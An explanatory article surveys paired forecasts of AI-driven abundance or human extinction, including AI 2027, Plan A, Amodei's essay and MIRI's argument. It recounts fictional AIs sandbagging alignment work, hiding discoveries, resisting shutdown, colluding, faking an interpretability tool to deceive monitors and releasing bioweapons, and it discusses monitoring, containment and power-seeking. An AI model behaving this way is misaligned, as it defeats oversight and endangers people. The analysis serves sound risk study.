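# Advanced AI, prosperity or extinction: the paired scenarios and what each would require

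## The two outcomes and the scenarios that describe them

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots that could do all the mental and physical work that people are now paid to do. Two opposed forecasts describe what could happen if they succeed. In one, output grows so fast that poverty and most disease disappear, and governments spread the gains widely enough for nearly everyone to live well. In the other, humans lose control of the same machines and die out. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters have presented the two together, often as alternative endings to a single story. They disagree about which is more likely, how soon either could happen, and whether a less extreme future is more likely than either.

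The scenarios share the premise of full automation. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) asks what would happen if machines could perform every task a human can, with AI doing the cognitive tasks and AI plus advanced robots doing the physical ones. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects the tasks that resist automation to delay the large gains. In the strict sense, full automation means that AI and robots can do every task people are paid for, and do it more cheaply than people. If a robot plumber works perfectly but costs more than a human plumber, the human plumber stays in work.

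Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically every mental task at least as well as a skilled person. This definition covers the mental half of Jones's premise but not the robots. Superintelligence is a later stage, in which AI is far better than the best humans at practically every mental task.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers or users intend, and a system is misaligned when they don't match. Extinction is the death of every human, not a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's say over its own future, with or without deaths. People often treat disempowerment and extinction as the same thing, but disempowerment can come years earlier, as it does in the best-known scenario.

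In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good linked the promise of advanced AI to its danger. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* described a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later pairs of scenarios keep this structure. The machine is equally capable in both, but it meets Good's condition of docility in only one.

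### Two lines on a chart

The simplest version of the two scenarios is in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025), by Wynne and Derr, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas who were not writing on the bank's behalf. They plot American output per person from 1870 to 2024 and extend it to 2050 in several ways. The historical trend is growth of about 1.9% a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer. That rate alone would make the average American about 60% richer by 2050.

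Wynne and Derr's preferred AI scenario departs very little from the trend. AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, the low end of a range from Goldman Sachs economists that runs up to 3 points. That leaves income about 3% above trend after the ten years, and Wynne and Derr put the difference in 2050 at a few thousand dollars per person.

The other two lines illustrate the "technological singularity", the idea that AI overtakes human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the "less benign" version, the machines turn malevolent and humanity goes extinct. Wynne and Derr label both lines hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on them. They also offer no model of how an economy would get from 1.9% a year to either outcome. The chart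 is therefore poor support for the claim that a central bank has forecast extinction or abundance.

### AI 2027: the road to the fork

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing steps, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. The web edition (AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*) lists about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people among its inputs. The team first wrote the ending in which everyone dies, because it seemed most plausible to them. They later added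 the hopeful ending, which starts from the same branching point.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever firm is ahead. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and the authors measure the speedup as a multiplier. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, which means that a week of research with AI help yields as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. The theft keeps China's leading company, DeepCent, within months of OpenBrain despite having far less computing power for training and running AI.

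In March 2027 Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster because coding is only one of the bottlenecks in research. Progress is 10 times faster by June and about 50 times faster by September, when OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human.

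Agent-4 is misaligned because of how it was trained, not out of malice. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part aimed at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders could not tell honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 therefore ends up driven to finish tasks, push research forward, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, because those drives scored well. It reasons in long strings of numbers rather than in English, so its makers can no longer read its thinking. It plans to build its own successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company's written rules.

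OpenBrain finds evidence, though not proof, that Agent-4 is deceiving it. Agent-3, which monitors the newer system, discovers that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research. Noise ought to make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been putting effort into doing this work badly. Probes that look for particular patterns of internal activity also keep detecting apparent thoughts of deception and takeover, though such probes give false alarms. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a note that such scheming could very plausibly go undetected, in which case OpenBrain would never face the choice that leads to the two endings.

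The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but DeepCent is two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending, while in the other two members vote differently and it decides 6–4 to slow down.

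### The race ending

OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November 2027 Agent-5 is working inside the company, where it builds a fake tool for reading AI systems' thoughts. The tool gives correct answers in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are benign. The committee sees only reassuring evidence and grants Agent-5 more autonomy. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The President declines, reasoning that America is winning.

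The authors judge that December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Nobody has died by then, but humans have been disempowered, two and a half years before their extinction. Hardly anyone notices, because the next two years look like the prosperous outcome.

Agent-5 is released to the public in 2028. People lose their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 in government manage the transition so well that people are glad to be replaced. New medicines arrive weekly. The United States and China open special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, most of which make more factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The two countries are also in an arms race, which they end in 2029 with a treaty to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose supposed goal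 is for both nations to flourish. But the Chinese system is misaligned too, and Consensus-1 is really the product of a bargain between the two AIs.

By the end of 2029 most people live on a luxurious basic income. Consensus-1 waits because it puts certainty ahead of speed. In early 2030 the robot economy runs out of room and spreads around human settlements for about three months, until humans get too much in the way. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

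### The slowdown ending

The slowdown starts with an interrogation. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and asks isolated copies saved in different weeks the same questions. The copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and had hidden the discovery, because humans could have used it to align Agent-4's successor to their own rules.

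OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. The company doesn't train that reasoning to look good, because doing so would only teach the system to hide things. Safer-1 is weaker (a multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70) and still misaligned, but researchers can read its plans. They compare its written reasoning with the rules they meant to instil and, after many failed attempts, find a training method that produces an aligned model, Safer-2, in January 2028.

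Meanwhile the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to close the five next-largest American projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The enlarged Oversight Committee takes control of the project. Some of its members daydream about taking over the world but hold back, partly because of moral qualms and partly because everyone can read everyone else's conversations with the AI.

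In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives with Safer-4 in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending, where it arrives in December 2027. Human researchers can no longer keep up, AI systems have written most of the safety case, and some of the staff beg for more time but are refused. Safer-4 happens to be aligned. In July, DeepCent's misaligned AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources of space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House, and a treaty follows. By 2029 there is a basic income and poverty has ended even in developing countries, but inequality of wealth has soared, with "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs" above even the richest. In 2030 the AIs help to stage a bloodless coup in China, countries join a world government under obvious American control, and people begin to settle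 the solar system.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the economy of 2028 in both branches with almost the same sentences about job losses, happy displaced workers, stratospheric growth and generous politicians. Somebody living through that year could not tell from rising incomes which branch they were in. The branches differ in whether the AI in charge has the goals its makers intended, which the public cannot see.

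Alignment alone is not enough for the good ending. AI Futures Project's summary of the story describes a superintelligence aligned to senior company and government figures, who "thankfully" use their power in a way that is largely good for the world. The group endorses the choice to slow down rather than race, but not the rest of the route. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland agreed that the good ending needs several strokes of luck. The team had tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took more than a few months to solve, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. This is weak evidence because it shows only that one team failed to imagine such an ending, although that team wanted to succeed.

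### What the authors have changed

The year in AI 2027's title was the one its authors considered most likely for AGI when they published it. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The scenario has coding automated in March 2027, but Lifland's median for that was 2030. In July 2025 AI Futures Project added a note that moved the median in its forecast back by a year and a half.

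The forecast dates then moved earlier again. The group now tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was the growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and revised their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months. Newspapers had covered the earlier delay, one under a headline about an expert postponing the possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says those articles contained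 substantial errors.

In mid-2026, after publishing a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again and moved the dates slightly closer. It judged that events were running at 70–90% of the speed of the 2025 scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The same assessment includes predictions that have not come true, such as China merging its AI companies into one national effort. The forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude the possibility that governments or companies slow it down.

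### Other ways of dividing the future

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that writes for European policymakers, sorts the possibilities by two other variables. The first is speed, meaning whether automated research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off. The second is concentration, meaning whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control the most advanced systems. Together they give five scenarios, each with two endings.

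In the scenario "Plateau", good training data runs short and investors lose patience. One company then gambles on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary and widely available tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and outsiders strip out its safeguards. Hackers then overwhelm small firms and local governments. Neither ending comes close to extinction. Which ending follows depends on a technical result that nobody can choose, rather than on a committee vote as in *AI 2027*.

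"Plateau" has progress levelling off by late 2026. In mid-2026, AI Futures Project judged that real progress was moving at 70–90% of the pace described in a much faster scenario. That is strong evidence against a plateau by late 2026, though it doesn't rule out a later one.

Concentration of AI has both dangers and benefits in these scenarios. CFG treats it as a danger in its own right. In "Silicon blackmail", one ending of the scenario "Big AI", a handful of firms are too powerful for even governments to challenge. Openness also causes trouble, as in "Decentralised mayhem". In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the seized compute lets OpenBrain slow down and still win, but this concentration also leaves a committee in control of the future.

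*Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the theoretical computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, first divides futures by how far the technology goes. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls and people come to see AI roughly as they see nuclear power. Two worlds assume a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, with AI still a tool. "Futurama" is the good version. "AI-Dystopia" has nearly the same technology but a worse society, with mass surveillance, lost jobs and riches for a tiny elite. Aaronson and Barak allow that people might disagree about which of these two names fits a given future. The last two worlds assume AI that improves itself without human help and behaves like an alien civilisation. In "Singularia", it treats people as a benevolent god would. In "Paperclipalypse", it is hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out.

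If AI remains a tool, the outcome depends on who owns it and how governments regulate it. If AI becomes capable enough to act for itself, the outcome depends on its attitude to people, which is the question of alignment. A reader commenting on the post thought this explained a long-running quarrel between two camps of AI critics, because one debates Futurama against AI-Dystopia, the other debates Singularia against Paperclipalypse, and each takes its own pair for granted. Aaronson and Barak want rules that spread access to AI if Futurama is the likely world, but think that only a militarily enforced worldwide halt could help if Paperclipalypse is. They give no probabilities, and they warn that the real future may mix these worlds or move from one to another.

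### What a scenario can establish

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to argue with but less likely to come true. Speaking from memory, Lifland put the chance that an AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%, and that is one of dozens of guesses. Choosing the most likely event at every step creates another error, because it leaves out events that are unlikely in any given month but likely to happen eventually. Lifland's example on AXRP was a wild event with a 3% chance each month. The chance of at least one such event in the sixty months from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is about 84%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few of them.

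The team wrote the second ending partly to show what success would take, and partly because it feared that a single ending would make it look more certain than it was. Having two endings does not imply that they are equally likely. Because the story gives specific quantities and months, the team could grade it a year later, and a critic can point to the step where it first goes wrong.

*AI 2027* can only stipulate the answer to its central question, whether humanity learns to make AI loyal to anyone. In the race ending humanity never does, as Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, replying to the proposal that individuals should have their own loyal AI. In the slowdown ending humanity learns how within about three months, because the authors decided that it would.

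## The case that prosperity can be managed

Optimists have to show that advanced AI would produce gains large enough to matter and that people could collect those gains without losing control of the machines. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described the gains at length. The most detailed proposal for managing them comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and whose leader expects things to go badly.

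### A century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei starts from a system he calls "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work through a computer like a remote employee, and carry out tasks that last days or weeks. It would have no body but could direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and his forecasts cover the five to ten years after it appears.

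To estimate what such a country could achieve, Amodei borrows the economist's idea of marginal returns. Extra intelligence does little when something else is scarce, just as extra pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Cells grow at their own speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict however intelligent the forecaster, laws and habits limit what people will allow, and nothing travels faster than light. Some of these constraints loosen with time, for instance if researchers invent an experiment in a dish that replaces one on live animals. Amodei therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

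His strongest example is biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress. Examples include gene editing with CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He argues that the rate of such discoveries is limited more by talent than by laboratory time, because a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used as a general gene editor. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large population of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

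Amodei concludes from this that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Clinical trials worry him less. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked well, in nine months.

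Amodei expects the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He acknowledges that he did not use a rigorous method to produce the list, and some items have better support than others. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A century at that rate would cut them by 87%, so his forecast for deaths requires only a modest improvement on the existing trend. The lifespan forecast is weaker. Amodei extrapolates from the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. But he concedes that this gain came mostly from preventing premature deaths, many of them in childhood, while the next doubling would require slowing ageing.

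He is less confident about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence than a disease might be. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year. Half would come from using AI to make better economic decisions, and half from the spread of new technology. He bases the first half on East Asian economies that grew at about 10% a year. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person, and ignoring population growth, 20% a year gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure is close to China's level.

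Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI, deny its rivals chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. He thinks people will keep their jobs for a while after powerful AI arrives, because they will still do some tasks relatively well. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense. He thinks a large basic income might be a small part of the solution, but admits that he doesn't know what the rest would be.

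Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he acknowledges that essays like his can look like propaganda. The larger limitation is that he assumes the AI is aligned. He argues, with reasons, that a well-behaved "country of geniuses" would be enormously useful, but he leaves open how to build one.

### Plan A, year by year

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries all behave as they naturally would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when doing so is in their interest.

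In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi (2026) recounts a scenario in which a series of alarming AI releases in the late 2020s convinces Washington that it has lost control of events. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the government adopts a plan in 2029. The president offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts because it shares American fears about the speed of change and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Each country can inspect the data centres that hold the other's chips, so the deal does not depend on trust.

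Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, quote him on the four principles behind the deal. First, governments buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. Second, AI companies publish how they train their systems, so outsiders can see what values the systems are meant to have. Third, the technology spreads widely enough that no small group of executives or officials controls it. Fourth, if the deal collapses, governments destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race would start from roughly the old position.

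From the early 2030s, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable an AI may be, and they raise it together. Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, train systems up to the ceiling and sell them worldwide. Other countries follow the same rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

The authors want to move quickly because they don't expect the deal to last. Alexander points to New START, the American-Russian nuclear weapons treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear agreement, which lasted barely two years. The authors also assume that China hides about 1.5% of its chips for a secret military project, which they calculate would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would let smaller and smaller groups build dangerous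 systems. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent.

In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capability at about the level of the best human experts. AIs at this level may not be fully aligned, so their operators contain and monitor them, on the theory that these measures can control a system as clever as a top human, though not a superintelligence.

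The AIs then work on alignment. The operators use whatever honest work they can get from these systems to produce more trustworthy ones, which then do research that the operators could not have relied on the earlier ones to do. Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in ten years, but thinks that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than humans might do it in a few. People also have to decide what values the AIs should have and whose instructions they should follow.

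The handover comes around 2040, when the governments are very certain that the AIs are aligned. The AIs get the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so they could refuse to launch missiles in a coup. Human leaders, elected or unelected, still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the story. If the AIs asked to wait until 2100 to be sure the next step was safe, he would let them.

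### The economy under Plan A

Even during the slowdown, growth is very fast by ordinary standards. Rodriguez and Cox put growth at about 85% by 2032–33, after which the governments cap it at one doubling a year through tradable limits on compute. The governments impose the cap partly to prevent another arms race. In Alexander's example, if the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. The governments also confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. *AI 2027* has similar zones in its race ending.

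AI soon does most office work. The government makes up the lost income with a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to everyone. Alexander puts it at $25,000 per person when it begins in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. In the interview Kokotajlo describes people who feel incredibly rich, because robots have built them new homes and almost everything is cheap. But their political parties and ideologies are breaking up.

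Accounts of these numbers differ. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, criticised the scenario for forecasting growth of 50% in 2032 and about $1 million a year for each American in 2035. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) disputes much else in his criticism, but not those two figures. A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is an average of about 70% a year, which is compatible with either account.

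The dividend is harder to interpret. It rises 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles once a year grows only fourfold, so it can't be a constant share of an economy growing under the cap. The payment is instead tied to compute, which grows faster than the rest of the economy. Every amount is also adjusted for extreme falls in prices, so a figure of $1.6 million is a poor guide to what a person could buy at today's prices.

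Even the lower growth figures are far above what most economic models produce. RAND, an American research organisation, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it fully replaces them and is safe, aligned and successfully deployed. The second world grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, which RAND presents as an upper bound on the benefit. Krier objects that Plan A moves too quickly from an AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace nearly all labour.

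Zvi also finds the projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. The technical part probably would, since containment and alignment research don't depend on a 64-fold dividend. The political part depends more on growth. The plan's case against a complete halt rests partly on the view that people and governments will stay in an agreement only if it keeps paying them. An economy growing at 5% a year could still pay a dividend, but voters who had lost their jobs would have much less reason to be patient.

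### The authors' own odds

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates that even if governments adopted it, the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%, which he likens to making everyone play Russian roulette. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the roughly 85% chance of then avoiding catastrophe gives about a 4–17% chance that the world does both. The remaining probability includes some futures that avoid disaster because alignment turns out to be easy or AI progress stalls. But overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

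Several conditions have to hold together. Andy Masley, an early reviewer whom Zvi quotes, lists rapid AI progress, alignment that is currently very difficult, AI that readily substitutes for human work, and good global government. Masley reports having no idea whether any of these is true, but had trouble finding holes in the conclusions drawn from them. Alignment also has to be hard enough that Plan A is needed, but not so hard that it takes fifty years, because the deal would probably collapse before then.

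This last condition creates some tension in the plan. Governments may extend the pause for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but the plan rejects a longer halt at the outset on the grounds that treaties decay and hidden projects catch up. Those pressures would be worse in 2045 than in 2035, so permission to extend the pause is less useful than it appears.

The prosperity scenario also requires governments to act far more wisely than usual. Alexander explains this by saying that AI forecasters and advisers with a record of being right would convince voters and politicians about which policies work. That assumes people would trust AI advice in the same years that operators were containing AIs because they might be misaligned.

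### Wishful politics and state power

Krier called the politics naive, since China agrees on the grounds that the plan is supposed to fix everything. The authors answered that China is losing under present conditions and will realise this as American AI improves. Another critic, whom Zvi quotes, thinks China might accept equality with the United States but never a deal that enshrined American superiority. Yet another expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, there is no deal that both governments would sign.

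Zvi replies that political action looks impossible until a crisis comes. In January 2020, few people would have predicted months of lockdown and trillions of dollars in cash payments. That response is good evidence that governments can take drastic measures at home, but weaker evidence that two rivals could let each other inspect their most valuable industry for ten years. Kokotajlo offers a closer comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly during the Second World War, even while the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. But the two countries were already fighting a common enemy, and their alliance broke down soon after that enemy's defeat.

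A reader of *AI 2040* noticed that it leaves out an obvious possibility, that the American government takes over the AI companies. The government has emergency powers over industry and precedents for nationalisation, and in an election about AI the candidate with the simplest solution might win. The reader also doubted that a government would leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed the technology was dangerous enough to need a deal with China. *AI 2027* includes a partial version of this takeover, in which the president forces the leading firms' compute into a single project.

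Responding to Krier's charge of "de facto" nationalisation, the authors say that they don't propose it and that public scrutiny would make it harder for officials to bully companies. Their reply makes clear what they recommend, but not why a frightened government would stop at regulation. They don't have to explain that because their ground rule is that America makes only good decisions.

The technologist Ramez Naam, quoted by Zvi, grants that Plan A has anti-authoritarian intentions but calls its controls on computing "a recipe for authoritarianism". Krier also fears the state more than the companies, arguing that governments have historically committed the worst abuses. The authors respond that the American president can already commandeer AI firms or block their sales, and that Plan A would spread the most advanced systems among more firms and countries. In the comments under their response,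 however, they concede that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to behave badly.

### Too slow for some critics, too fast for others

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok argues against any slowdown. He thinks AI has become both safer and more capable because customers want products they can control. He asks what researchers could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model of 2026, any safer. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that under the plan companies would advance quickly to the level of top human experts and only then pause. That answers the point about 2023, because researchers would have highly capable systems to study during the pause. It does not address Tabarrok's claim that the market will keep making AI safer. Kokotajlo rejects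 that claim because a sufficiently clever misaligned system could hide its faults until it no longer needed to.

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Alexander makes the same appeal to people who want faster progress, arguing that Plan A would give them a cure for cancer by 2035, sooner than many of them expect one without any slowdown.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, wants a complete halt. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. He argues that people who use AIs to study alignment would probably converge on wrong answers and continue when they should stop. He thinks the plan's best feature is that it might produce enough alarming evidence to cause a halt. Plan A is sympathetic to a shutdown but considers it unstable and hard to sell.

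In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on a draft of the plan, uses the plan's own numbers to object to it. The plan freezes most software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips keeps growing. Compute rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would therefore run 25 times faster and could be over in two weeks. In 2040, it would run about 600 times faster and could be over in less than a day.

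Plan A's safeguard is a mutual threat to destroy the data centres of whoever cheats. Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out, because retaliation would destroy its own data centres and much of its economy. He leans towards the opposite design, which bans new chips and lets software improve slowly, though he accepts that this could produce systems whose reasoning is harder to read. How much his objection matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster intelligence explosion can hardly make things worse, but if the risk is 10%, a failed Plan A could raise it a great deal.

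Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would lean toward the plan if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. Since he is confident of neither, he suggests that the two camps agree now on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and become more willing to slow down if enough of them occur. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone could make the agreement binding, because developers have already rushed past several things that people used to call red lines.

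## The case that advanced AI would kill everyone

Nate Soares's call for a complete halt rests on an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made for about twenty years. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but soon came to think that it should work to prevent one from causing a disaster. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) summarizes the argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents it at length. Opponents treat the book as the version to answer. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, from a company whose critics say its AI work will destroy the world, calls the book the nearest thing to a canonical case.

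In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They consider that an easy prediction, but they are much less sure when someone will build one. Their argument has five premises.

1. AI will not stop at human level. Machines that match people at most mental tasks will go on to surpass them by a wide margin.
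2. Systems that capable will pursue goals, meaning that they will keep steering events towards particular outcomes and find ways around obstacles.
3. Present training methods do not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
4. A superintelligence with other goals would be able to take control, and would use up the resources that people need to live.
5. There may be no second try, because the first serious failure could leave nobody alive to correct it.

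### From ability to extinction

MIRI supports the first premise mainly by comparing hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power can take little more than connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains could not grow so easily, because larger heads would have required a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best players.

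MIRI also writes that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In comments on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that this seemed false of chess, mathematics, essays and code, and a defender conceded that the sentence was hyperbole. The first premise doesn't depend on this claim, because it only requires machines to surpass human level eventually. How long that takes matters more for the fifth premise.

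In the second premise, a system has a goal if it keeps adjusting its plan to reach an outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish does this when it continues towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce the same persistence in more general systems. A system that gives up at the first obstacle won't finish a long engineering project, so a company that rewards finished projects also selects for persistence.

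The danger is that nearly any goal would give an AI system reason to treat a shutdown or a change of goal as an obstacle, and to seek money, computing power and influence. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence: agents with very different final aims have reason to seek the same means. Some researchers have tried to prove it mathematically, but philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such proofs, and one of its targets is a model that Soares co-wrote in 2015. If Thorstad is right, the premise could still be true, but it would rest on informal reasoning and on how actual systems behave.

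The third premise follows from the way companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. MIRI divides the resulting problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would stay safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit, and inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty, because developers can't yet do it even for an imperfect goal.

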